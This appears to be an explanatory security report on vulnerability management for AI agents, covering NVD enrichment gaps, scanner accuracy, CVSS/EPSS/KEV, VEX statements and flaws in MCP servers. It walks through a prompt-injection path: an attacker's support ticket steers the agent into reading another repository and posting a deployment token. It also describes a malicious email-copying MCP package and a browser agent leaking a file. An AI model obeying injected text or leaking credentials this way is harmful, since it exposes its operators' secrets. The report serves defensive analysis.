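For many years, scanners could rely on the NVD to add product names to nearly every CVE. In a process they call enrichment, NVD analysts add severity scores and applicability statements, which use CPE names to identify the affected products and versions. The inspector general found that writing these statements is slow manual work and that, together with severity scoring, it took about 80% of enrichment time.

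NIST's CVE enrichment broke down in February 2024, when the contract for it lapsed. The backlog grew from about 13,000 CVEs in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE (NIST, 2026). It had enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020 and were still growing.

The NVD now gives priority to a CVE if it meets at least one of three conditions, which Help Net Security sets out:

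- It is in the KEV catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.
- It affects software that the US federal government uses.
- It affects critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and network security products.

A library counts as critical only when software in one of the critical categories includes it and needs it to work. An agent's packages may qualify if a federal agency uses them, but neither agent frameworks nor MCP servers have their own category.

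NIST gives all other new CVEs the status "Not Scheduled". They remain in the NVD with their original descriptions and references, but NIST has no plan to add product names. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and it will take up requests as resources allow. NIST also moved its entire backlog of CVEs from before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled", and may return to some of them later.

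A scanner that searches the NVD by CPE name cannot find a CVE that has no CPE name. The scanner usually gives no error or warning, so the result looks the same as for a package with no known flaws. A user could read on the CVE's page that it affects mcp-server-git, but only if they already knew the CVE existed.

CVE-2025-68144 went 118 days without product data in the NVD. An early copy of its page, NVD's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), names the package only in the description. According to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the NVD added a product name on 14 April 2026, one day before the new policy. If its analysts had not reached the record by then, it would have moved into "Not Scheduled" with the rest of the backlog. Scanners that used GitHub's advisories could match the flaw from the first evening.

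The product name may not help much even now. A scanner needs a mapping from PyPI's `mcp-server-git` to the product `model_context_protocol_servers` from the vendor `lfprojects`, but the example company's inventory gives the supplier as Anthropic. The name is also too broad, because the same code repository contains other MCP servers. A scanner could report the flaw for a company that runs one of those servers and has never installed the Git one.

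### How much data is missing since the change

In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) counted 13,441 CVEs that appeared between 15 April and 15 June 2026, excluding rejected ones. NIST had marked 5,099 of them (38%) as not scheduled and selected the other 8,342 for enrichment. Of those selected, 6,755 had received CPE names, so about half of the new CVEs had product names from the NVD.

Bos works for a company that sells replacement enrichment data, so the company benefits if the gap looks large. Some of the missing names were probably late, since the count included CVEs only days old. The 38% is more informative because those CVEs were not pending. Neither figure measures how many flaws scanners missed, because many scanners combine the NVD with other sources.

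The NVD's totals are harder to interpret. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) recorded the number of "Not Scheduled" CVEs on the NVD dashboard almost every day. The count fell from 123,755 on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, including several drops of nearly 20,000. Jericho, who works on a competing database, could not tell where the missing 76,967 had gone.

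NIST announced that it would move older CVEs marked "deferred" into a category called "Modified After Enrichment", in batches over about two weeks. Jericho left that category out of the analysis, which likely explains much of the fall. Those CVEs had already been enriched once, so the early totals probably overstated how many records lacked product names.

NIST is still changing the NVD. In August 2026, it asked for public input on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In October, BaseFortify's *Make Sense of It All* (2026) described a new "Affected Products" feature in the NVD and noted that CVE records can also contain product information. This could fill part of the gap if scanners are updated to read it. However, the CVE record for CVE-2025-68144 gives the product as `servers` and the fixed release as 2025.12.17, so a scanner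 would still need to get the package name from another source.

### Missed matches and false matches

A scanner with good package data can still miss a vulnerability if the vulnerable code has no entry of its own in the inventory. If a developer copies the mcp-server-git source files into the example company's repository, the flaws are copied too, but without the package name and release number that would identify them to a scanner. The same happens when someone installs a program by hand in a container image. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites large-scale measurements showing that many popular images contain manually installed software that common SBOM generators miss.

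A renamed fork doesn't match the package name in the advisory. If another developer published a modified mcp-server-git as `team-git-tools` 1.0, a lookup under that name would return nothing until somebody wrote a separate advisory. Mapping the fork back to the original package wouldn't show whether it was vulnerable, because its version 1.0 would count as older than 2025.12.18 whether or not its developer had copied the fixes. The company would need to compare the code, or find the commit where the fork split off and check which fixes it has received since.

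Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, or publish one much later. Release 2025.9.25 of mcp-server-git fixed a flaw by removing the git_init tool on 25 September 2025, but GitHub's advisory did not appear until 17 December. For those 83 days, a lookup of the older release used by the example agent would not have shown the flaw. Delaying an advisory can give users time to upgrade before attackers learn the details, but a company that upgrades only after a lookup shows a flaw gets no benefit from the delay. If the advisory never appears, the company will remove the flaw only if it reviews the code or upgrades routinely.

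False matches often come from backports. A Linux distribution, for instance, may copy a security fix into an older release of a library and keep most of the old version number. A scanner that compares this number with the original project's range of affected versions will report a flaw that is no longer there. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* identifies backports as one reason version information is hard to interpret. To avoid this error, the scanner needs the distribution's own advisories, which can state the exact patched build.

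Translating between CPE and package names causes both false positives and false negatives, a problem that *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) calls well documented. Loosening the search catches more spellings but also returns unrelated products with similar names, so looser matching alone cannot solve the problem.

### How accurate scanners are

Mandl and colleagues ran the most controlled recent comparison of how tools look up vulnerabilities in a given package version. They built a reference set of 1,000 entries from OSV, each pairing an exact package version with a vulnerability that affects it. The set has 250 entries each from PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript), Maven (Java) and NuGet (.NET). They gave five tools the same packages and versions, so failing to find a dependency could not lower a tool's score. They rebuilt the reference set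 after the test to confirm that OSV had not changed in the meantime.

Recall is the share of entries in the reference set that a tool found. Overlap is the share of the tool's reports that were also in the reference set.

| Tool | PyPI entries found, of 250 | PyPI overlap | Recall, all ecosystems | Average overlap, all ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 234 | 72% | 96% | 78% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 | 40% | 95% | 54% |
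| Dependency-Track | 172 | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| Snyk | 237 | 67% | 90% | 71% |
| OSS Index | 195 | 53% | 61% | 80% |

A tool's overall recall can be a poor guide to its recall on a particular agent's packages. Dependency-Track found every Maven and npm entry but missed 78 of the 250 for PyPI, where the example agent gets its packages. Snyk had slightly lower overall recall but missed only 13 of the PyPI entries.

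Reports outside the low overlap figures may still be correct. The study used OSV as the answer key, so a genuine vulnerability missing from OSV counted against any tool that reported it. GitHub's 54% is particularly odd because OSV imports GitHub's advisories, though differences in how the study matched identifiers may partly explain it. Errors in OSV's ranges would also count as correct answers. The study therefore measures agreement with OSV under good conditions: well-known packages, exact names and stable releases.

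Using two tools helps more than the individual scores suggest. Trivy missed 39 of the 1,000 entries and GitHub's database missed 52, but the paper's pairwise counts imply that together they would have missed only four. The company would also have to look through the extra reports from both.

Scanners' results differ much more when each tool also has to work out which packages a program contains. *Software Dark Matter* cites an earlier comparison in which nine tools scanned the same Java and JavaScript application and reported anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. Zhou and colleagues started from lock files and got much closer totals. Across the projects they scanned in four languages, the scanner Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy 5,555. Most of the disagreement between scanners may therefore come from the package inventory, although on the Python projects alone, Grype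 still reported 148 vulnerabilities and Trivy 109.

Agreement between scanners is also weak evidence that a flaw affects the program. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts by hand, from 16 projects with fewer than 20 alerts each, and confirmed only nine. They call the other 104 false positives, a rate of 92%. Most of these alerts correctly identified an affected version in the project, but the project never used the vulnerable part. One old Ruby library produced ten alerts in a project that never loaded the affected modules.

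Checking whether the programs called the vulnerable functions cut the 113 alerts to 42, including all nine confirmed ones. This check is hard to automate for most languages because advisories rarely name the vulnerable function in machine-readable form. Go's vulnerability database does name it, and an automated check for Go cut 121 alerts in 12 projects to 31. The 92% figure rests on a small sample and on human judgement about what an attacker could reach, so it may not carry over to agents. An agent's model can choose any tool the host offers, so it is risky to assume that nothing will call a particular function in an MCP server.

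The example company can easily test part of its setup. It adds mcp-server-git 2025.7.1 to a test inventory and runs the scanner, which should report all three CVEs. It then changes the version to 2025.11.25 and scans again, which should report only CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145. A final scan with version 2025.12.18 should report none of the three. If the first scan finds none of them, the scanner is probably searching for the wrong package name or using a database that has no package data for these flaws.

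## Deciding which known vulnerabilities matter for a given agent

A scan of the example agent finds three vulnerabilities in mcp-server-git and will probably find more in the orchestration library's dependencies. Almost every agent would soon fail the simplest rule, which is to deploy only when a scan finds nothing.

### Why a rule of "no known vulnerabilities" fails

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has 400 packages and each has an independent 2% chance of an open finding on any given day. The chance of at least one finding is 1 − 0.98^400, or about 99.97%, and the expected number is eight. Even at 0.2% per package, about 55% of such agents would fail a rule that allows no open findings. Real packages are not independent, because one flaw can affect several that share code. This lowers the chance of failure somewhat, but not enough to make the rule practical.

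The rule also gives teams a reason to keep an incomplete inventory. A scanner reports nothing for a package that isn't listed, so the team with the least complete inventory is the most likely to pass.

The number of published vulnerabilities has made all of this harder. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

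Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, or 1,363 so far in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) divides the number of flaws with new evidence of exploitation by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Of the 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026, 148 had been public for more than a year. The 1.4% is therefore not the chance that attackers will exploit a new CVE, and they will start exploiting some of this year's CVEs later.

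Other counts differ, mostly because they use different definitions. Google found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Cisco's Talos research unit found that additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37% over a year, while published CVEs rose 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release had 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws.

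In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and allowed them to defer action on lower-risk ones. Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* lists the order's four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. A scanner can look up known exploitation for any CVE, but exposure depends entirely on how the company has set up its agent.

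### What CVSS, EPSS and KEV measure

Three public signals help to rank findings. They measure different things, and a flaw can rank high on one and low on another.

| Signal | What it provides | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity from 0 to 10 | How likely an attack is |
| EPSS | Estimated probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days | How much damage an attack would do |
| KEV | A list of flaws that attackers have exploited | Exploitation that CISA has not confirmed or listed |

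The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw by how hard it is to exploit and how much it could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Difficulty covers factors including whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something first. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. Databases normally publish the base score, which describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for a particular company's network. A flaw's score can also differ between CVSS versions. The git_init flaw in mcp-server-git, CVE-2025-68143, scores 8.8 under version 3 and 6.5 under version 4, so a rule that blocks "high" vulnerabilities would stop the agent under version 3 but allow it under version 4.

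The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates daily how likely attackers are to target each CVE in the next 30 days, using evidence such as published exploit code and past attacks. Each estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world. If an agent has 200 findings at 1% each, and they are independent, there is an 87% chance that attackers will target at least one of those flaws somewhere within 30 days. EPSS may underestimate the risk from flaws in agent tools because it is trained partly on data from sensors that recognise attacks in network traffic. Those sensors could easily miss an attack that works by manipulating a model into making an ordinary-looking tool call.

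According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021. To enter it, a flaw needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw has been exploited, but its absence from the catalogue does little to show that it is safe. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait for attackers. In the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed. The comparison favours VulnCheck, which promotes a larger catalogue of its own, but the attacks on its machines are direct evidence of exploitation.

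Before release 1.3.0, Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, had a web address for checking users' code that also ran the code, without requiring a login. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a CVSS score of 9.8. CISA added it to KEV on 5 May 2025, four weeks after the CVE appeared, and its EPSS estimate rose above 90% during 2025. All three signals eventually indicated a serious risk, but a company that acted only on KEV would have waited four weeks to respond.

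Such a company would have taken longer to catch two later Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Attackers used them to break into VulnCheck's machines, where they collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and tried to move on to other systems. Neither flaw was in KEV when VulnCheck published its report. An agent-building tool is an attractive target because it often stores keys to several other services. None of the three signals records which keys a particular company has stored in it.

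### VEX statements

CVSS scores, EPSS scores and KEV listings are the same for everyone who runs a package. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a machine-readable format for recording whether a particular product is affected. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in an SBOM's components are not exploitable in the finished product, so the need for VEX is large.

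Each VEX statement names a vulnerability, a product and one of four statuses:

- Not affected: the vulnerability needs no action in this product.
- Affected: the product's users should act, and the statement should explain how.
- Fixed: this version of the product contains a fix.
- Under investigation: the author does not know yet.

A "not affected" statement also needs a reason. An agent can undermine most of the five standard justifications in ways that ordinary software does not.

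| Justification | What it means | What could make it false in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the vulnerable package | The agent installs the package while doing a task |
| Vulnerable code not present | The package is there without the affected code | A rebuild restores the original package |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the affected code | The model selects a tool that nobody used in testing |
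| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by an adversary | The code runs, but an attacker cannot supply the harmful input | The model copies text from a ticket into a tool's arguments |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection prevents the attack | The "protection" is an instruction in the system prompt |

CISA's 2022 guidance allows the last justification only if the protection blocks every known form of the attack and neither an attacker nor a user can turn it off. An instruction to the model doesn't qualify, because the model might not follow it, and neither does a setting that any administrator can change.

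Anyone can write a VEX statement. The author is usually the product's supplier, but may be a Linux distribution, a security researcher or the company that runs the product. The recipient decides whose statements to accept. A digital signature shows who wrote a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not how good the analysis is.

Whoever writes the statement also has to know the product, so the example company has to write the one about its own agent. Anthropic could state whether a given release of mcp-server-git contains a flaw, but only the company knows which tools its host passes to the model and which files the server can read.

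A wrong "not affected" statement is worse than a wrong "affected" one, because scanners that accept it will hide a real flaw, whereas the other error only leads to an unnecessary upgrade. Suppose the maintainers of the orchestration library state that it never runs a vulnerable file parser, but they have forgotten an optional plugin that does. Every company that accepts the statement will stop seeing the finding and have no reason to look again. It is safer to keep the original finding in the records and attach the statement to it, with its author, date and evidence, so that somebody can reverse the decision later.

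### Reachability in an agent

A flaw is reachable if an attacker can get the vulnerable code to run with input of their choosing. Static analysis checks for this by following function calls through the source code, while dynamic analysis records what the program does when it runs. Checking reachability can remove most findings in ordinary software, as it did in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

Static analysis is less helpful for an agent because orchestration code typically has one general function that runs whichever tool the model names. An analyser cannot determine that name in advance, so it either treats every tool as reachable or finds no route to any of them. The model chooses the tool at runtime in response to text, and anyone who can supply some of that text can try to influence the choice.

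Two properties of an agent therefore make a flaw more serious: an attacker can induce the model to call the vulnerable tool, or the vulnerable component holds credentials. CVE-2025-68145 in mcp-server-git can involve both. Suppose the example company has used the server's setting to restrict it to one code repository. A second repository on the same machine contains server configuration, including a deployment token that somebody saved there by mistake. An attack could go as follows:

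1. **Package.** The company has installed release 2025.7.1, in which the restriction does not work properly.
2. **Server.** The package runs as a local MCP server, under a user account that can read both repositories.
3. **Tool.** An attacker gets a ticket into the support queue. Its text asks the agent to look up a change in the second repository. The model calls a tool that displays changes and gives it that repository's location, and the server accepts the request.
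4. **Credential.** The result contains the deployment token, which is now part of the model's input. The model includes it in a reply on the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

The model might refuse at the third step, but the attacker can reword the ticket and try again. Stopping the server's user account from reading the second repository breaks the path more dependably, because the request then fails whatever the model does.

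The same example shows a limit of working from a list of CVEs. If the company had never turned the restriction on, this flaw would make no difference, because the server could already read both repositories. Upgrading would clear the finding but leave the token just as exposed.

Credentials can also raise the priority of a flaw that involves no tool. The process that runs the orchestration library holds the API key for the main model and the access token for the ticketing server. A bug that let an outsider read that process's memory or settings would expose both.

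### Tying VEX statements to recorded execution

Radanliev and colleagues tried to replace judgements about reachability with records of what an agent did. For each match between a component and a CVE, their software tests three conditions:

- Presence: the vulnerable component is on the component list.
- Activation: the agent used it during a recorded run.
- Feasibility: the environment's restrictions, for example on network access and privileges, would allow the attack.

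The software marks the product "affected" only if all three conditions hold, and "not affected" otherwise. Monitoring programs run beside the agent and record library loads, outgoing connections, tool calls and privilege levels. The software then writes a signed VEX statement linked to a sealed description of the run, including digests of the containers and models, so that somebody else can repeat it. In 100 repeats, the results were identical.

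The paper gives the example of a flaw in a library that makes web requests. If the network rules block all outgoing connections and the records show none, the agent is "not affected". If the same agent makes outside requests through its tools, it is "affected". About 28% of the matched vulnerabilities needed outgoing connections. The example agent would benefit less from this kind of filtering because it has to connect to the model provider and the ticketing vendor. It could at most block all other destinations.

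The study's data covered about 10,000 component entries, around 62% from real container images and public SBOMs and the rest from artificial dependency graphs. Matching these to 3,842 CVEs produced 6,120 labelled cases, of which 41% were labelled "affected". Precision here is the share of flagged cases labelled "affected" in the study, and F1 combines precision with recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
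|---|---|---|---|
| Matching components to CVEs only | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| CVSS score of 7.0 or more | Not given | Not given | 0.74 |
| EPSS ranking only | Not given | Not given | 0.69 |
| Matching plus execution records | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Compared with plain matching, false positives fell by 37% in medium-sized workloads and 42% in large ones. Monitoring added an average overhead of 8.4%.

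These scores are much weaker evidence than they appear. No independent set of correct answers exists for this kind of system, so the researchers used the output of their own three-condition rule as the answer key. They trained machine-learning models on the same execution records and measured how well the models reproduced the rule's labels, which the paper describes as a test of internal consistency. An F1 of 0.93 shows that the models learned the rule, but an attacker could still succeed where the rule labels a vulnerability "not affected".

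The scores for plain matching are also puzzling. If that method flags every match and 41% of the matches are affected, its precision should be 0.41 and its recall 1. A filtering step before the labelling may explain why the scores differ from these values.

Twelve specialists reviewed 250 of the statements. The reported agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) is between the specialists themselves, so it doesn't measure how often they agreed with the software.

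The method's treatment of missing records is a bigger problem for potential users. When Radanliev and colleagues deleted 10–30% of the monitoring events, the rule leaned towards "not affected". This is unsafe for a company deciding what to fix, because a crashed monitoring program would make vulnerabilities disappear from the list, yet they call it conservative and "a reliable safety floor". VEX has a suitable status for these cases, "under investigation", but the study's classification leaves it out.

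### When to suppress an unreachable finding

There is a good case for suppressing findings about vulnerabilities that an attacker cannot reach. Most of the alerts that Zhou and colleagues checked were false positives, and Radanliev and colleagues classified 44% of their matches as needing no action because the conditions for an attack were missing. Staff who must review all of these have less time for a flaw like the one in Langflow, and they may stop reading the alerts carefully.

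The main objection is that an agent's reachable paths can change even when its code does not. A new tool, a reworded system prompt, a different model behind the name "latest" or an unusual ticket can each lead the agent to use code it has never used before.

Testing cannot prove that an agent will never call a certain tool. If a company sends the agent 1,000 typical requests and it never calls the tool, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% of requests (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At 500 requests a day, that would be one or two calls a day. Attackers also write whatever requests are most likely to trigger the tool, so the rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what they could achieve.

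The objection is decisive against suppressing a finding because a tool went unused in testing. It has much less force when something outside the model blocks the path, such as file permissions, network rules or the removal of the vulnerable code. For the three findings in mcp-server-git, the relevant controls would be these:

| Finding | What the model would have to do | Control outside the model |
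|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Call the git_init tool | The host refuses every call to git_init |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Pass a harmful argument to one of two tools | The server's account cannot write to any files |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Name a repository outside the permitted one | The server's account cannot read other repositories |

For the first control, the host has to reject any call to git_init. Leaving the tool out of the model's tool list is not enough, because the model could still request it by name if an attacker's text mentioned it.

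A VEX statement that relies on such a control should record the package version, the digest of the tool list and the settings that enforce the control. If any of these changes, the status should go back to "under investigation" until somebody rechecks it. The company would have to do this for every finding for as long as the agent runs. Here it can avoid that work, because upgrading mcp-server-git to 2025.12.18 fixes all three flaws. Suppression makes more sense when no fix exists yet or when the fixed release would break the agent.

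## Problems disclosed in MCP servers

Upgrading fixes the example company's mcp-server-git, but the scan returned nothing for the ticketing server and would return nothing for most other MCP servers. Researchers have found far more problems in these servers than there are CVEs, and some serious kinds of problem rarely get a CVE.

### How many CVEs there are

It is surprisingly hard to count the CVEs, because "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 and got 119 hits, which they cut down in four steps:

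1. Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries left 108.
2. Removing records that used "MCP" in another sense left 36.
3. Removing records that mentioned the protocol only in passing left 28.
4. Removing incomplete or unconfirmed records left 24.

Only 11 of the 24 are in servers. Eight are in client applications, and five are in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build servers and clients.

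Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, searched the NVD in the same month and kept 35 of the 116 records it returned. All 35 are in open-source servers, so the fair comparison is 11 against 35. The two searches returned almost the same number of records, so the gap probably comes from the manual filtering. He and colleagues kept a record only if its description explicitly placed MCP in an AI context, and dropped records with missing information, so a badly written record of a real flaw could fail either test.

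At least two known flaws are missing from their list. One is CVE-2025-5276 in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, which Shi and colleagues use as their main example. The other is CVE-2025-6514 in the program mcp-remote, which is missing even though He and colleagues cite an article about it. Two reviewers had approved a sample of 30 exclusions, but a sample that small can easily miss a few errors.

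Shi and colleagues also read the security-related issues on the GitHub pages of 100 MCP server projects and found 18 more vulnerabilities, which brought their total to 53 in 45 servers. About a third of the total came from public issue pages rather than the NVD. The real share is probably higher, because they searched the NVD for every server but read the issues of only 100.

| Type | What goes wrong | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
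|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Input becomes part of a system command | 7 | 27 |
| Path traversal | A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 5 | 9 |
| Code execution or injection | Input runs as program code | 4 | 2 |
| Unauthorised access | A caller can do things that should need permission | 2 | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | A web page reaches a server on the visitor's own computer | 2 | 4 |
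| Server-side request forgery | The server contacts an address that an attacker chose | 0 | 3 |
| SQL injection | Input changes a database query | 0 | 2 |
| Other | | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 24 | 53 |

He et al. rate 14 of the 24 vulnerabilities they list as critical, seven as high, two as medium and one as low. These ratings look somewhat inflated. They rate all three mcp-server-git flaws as critical, although one of these, the git_init flaw, has two CVSS scores that are both below critical. People are also more likely to request a CVE for a serious flaw, so the list can't show how severe MCP flaws usually are.

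CloudSEK, a security company, counts more than 30 CVEs for MCP servers, clients and infrastructure in January and February 2026 alone, while He and colleagues count seven with 2026 identifiers. Both counts end in February 2026 and are already out of date, as more CVEs have followed. Akamai found flaws in servers that connect agents to three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. All three have CVEs, and the one for Apache Pinot has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

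### What a CVE lookup finds and misses

A lookup works best when a flaw is in a named package and a later release fixes it. One example is CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, a program that connects applications that support only local MCP servers to remote ones. The flaw allowed a malicious remote server to run commands on the user's computer, and release 0.1.16 fixed it. CloudSEK gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 and says users had downloaded the program nearly half a million times. The Langflow flaw that release 1.3.0 fixed is equally easy to match. However, a scanner that reads lock files will miss mcp-remote if its name appears only in a start-up command in the host's configuration.

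Before release 1.24.0, the official TypeScript SDK for MCP did not enable protection against DNS rebinding by default (CVE-2025-66414). A server built on an older release may have inherited this flaw without having its own CVE, so a vulnerability lookup will find it only if the inventory includes the server's transitive dependencies.

An MCP server is vulnerable to server-side request forgery if it contacts web addresses supplied by the agent without checking where they lead. Anyone who can influence the agent can then use the server to reach internal systems. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five cases of this flaw reported by the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, involving Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

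CVE-2026-14540 affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, and a lookup by name and version will find it. The record doesn't cover the other four servers, which each have their own code and would need their own records. JPMorgan's server is a fork of an Amazon project, and its flaw was introduced in the fork. One of its two tools for fetching documents checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address it received. The Amazon project never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so a lookup of that project would correctly find nothing.

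Most of the details about the cases other than Google's come from Mohiuddin. In May he predicted that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, and the five cases fit that prediction. But he was looking for this flaw, so they do not show how common it is. He offers an explanation in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, written under the name Syed (2026), where he argues that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body.

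**Disputed behaviour.** Researchers and maintainers sometimes disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. A host normally starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (the STDIO transport). Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore make the host run any command. The security company OX Security considers this a design flaw in MCP, because an application that accepts server settings from outsiders lets them run commands on its machine. It wants protection in the official SDKs, where one change would cover every application that uses them. Anthropic considers the behaviour intended, since the purpose of the transport is to start a program, and leaves it to application developers to control who can set the command.

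Anthropic is right that an SDK cannot generally distinguish a harmful command from a legitimate one. OX Security's argument is about what happens in practice, and there is some evidence for it. He et al. list CVE-2026-22252, overly permissive command execution in the chat application LibreChat, and CVE-2026-23523 in Dive, a desktop host where a malicious link could add an attacker's server configuration without adequate confirmation. Both CVEs are recorded against the applications. As long as Anthropic regards the transport as working correctly, a vulnerability lookup for the SDK will not flag it, so the company running the host has to check who can edit the host's configuration.

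Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Smith in Action* that they had a similar disagreement with the vendor of a widely used server for controlling web browsers. In their test, an agent opened an attacker's web page, clicked its file-upload button and uploaded a private file from the computer. Each tool worked as intended, but together they leaked the file. The vendor first replied that this was outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, it changed how the upload tool handles file paths.

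**Packages that turn malicious.** The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through Postmark. Its early releases worked as described, but release 1.0.16 added code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. CloudSEK calls this September 2025 incident the first confirmed case of a malicious MCP server in real use.

A CVE normally describes a mistake in legitimate software, so malicious packages rarely get one. OSV records them under identifiers that begin with `MAL`, and a scanner must check these records to report such packages. Pinning an earlier release of postmark-mcp would have kept the malicious code out until the next upgrade.

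**Hosted servers.** In June 2025, the project-management software company Asana told customers that a bug in its hosted MCP server could have exposed their data to users at other organisations. Customers had no release number to look up and nothing to upgrade. The example company is in the same position with its ticketing server, and would learn of such a flaw only if the vendor or a researcher disclosed it.

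### The official registry's status field

The MCP Registry is the official public catalogue of MCP servers. Each entry gives a server's name and description, points to a package or web address, and has a machine-readable status of "active", "deprecated" or "deleted". An "active" status does not mean that the server has passed a security check.

Under the moderation policy on the official MCP site, the registry's moderators remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work at all. The policy explicitly states that they do not remove servers that are low-quality, buggy or have security vulnerabilities. A server with a known critical flaw can therefore stay "active" indefinitely.

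A "deleted" status is still useful because it usually means that the moderators found one of the problems above. The entry stays readable through the registry's API so that other catalogues can drop the server too. The example company should record "deleted" as a finding and investigate before running the server. "Deprecated" is a reason to look for a replacement, and "active" should not affect the decision.

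The registry also gives little warning when a server changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained the servers' tool definitions, so changes to tool descriptions don't appear in the registry.

Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor an agent's host can distinguish a move from a takeover. A company can catch such a change by recording each server's host name in its inventory, and can then review the server again. Kraishan also found that 41% of the 8,900 servers changed "silently", though this includes servers whose developers only reworded a description.

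### What large scans have found

Several teams have looked for flaws themselves instead of waiting for reports. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* covers servers from GitHub and three MCP directories. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) ran servers on their own machines and sent them hostile input. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers on the public internet.

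| Study | Servers tested | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | 9,695 | AI-based code analysis, with random manual checks | 2,259 servers with problems other than missing authentication alone |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 31 text patterns applied to source code | 11.1% with a high-severity match, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | Code analysis with language models, including combinations of tools | 27,123 unconfirmed reports |
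| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Hostile input to running tools | 253 confirmed bugs in 118 servers |
| Padilla | 414 | Hostile requests over the internet | 68 vulnerabilities with advisories |

These numbers are not comparable, mainly because the teams counted different things. TrendAI found problems in 5,832 servers, then dropped 3,573 whose only problem was missing authentication. That was sensible, since a local server that only its own host can reach may not need a login. Even so, missing authentication accounts for 2,054 of the 4,982 remaining problems. The others include 880 cases of arbitrary file access, 476 of command injection and 211 of SQL injection.

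Estimates of how many MCP servers are vulnerable to request forgery vary widely. CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock Security that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers vulnerable. TrendAI counted 422 cases, or at most 4.4% of the servers it examined, and Kraishan's corrected figure for servers that fetch unchecked addresses is about 1%. The teams probably used different criteria for when a server that fetches web addresses counts as vulnerable, since different samples are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

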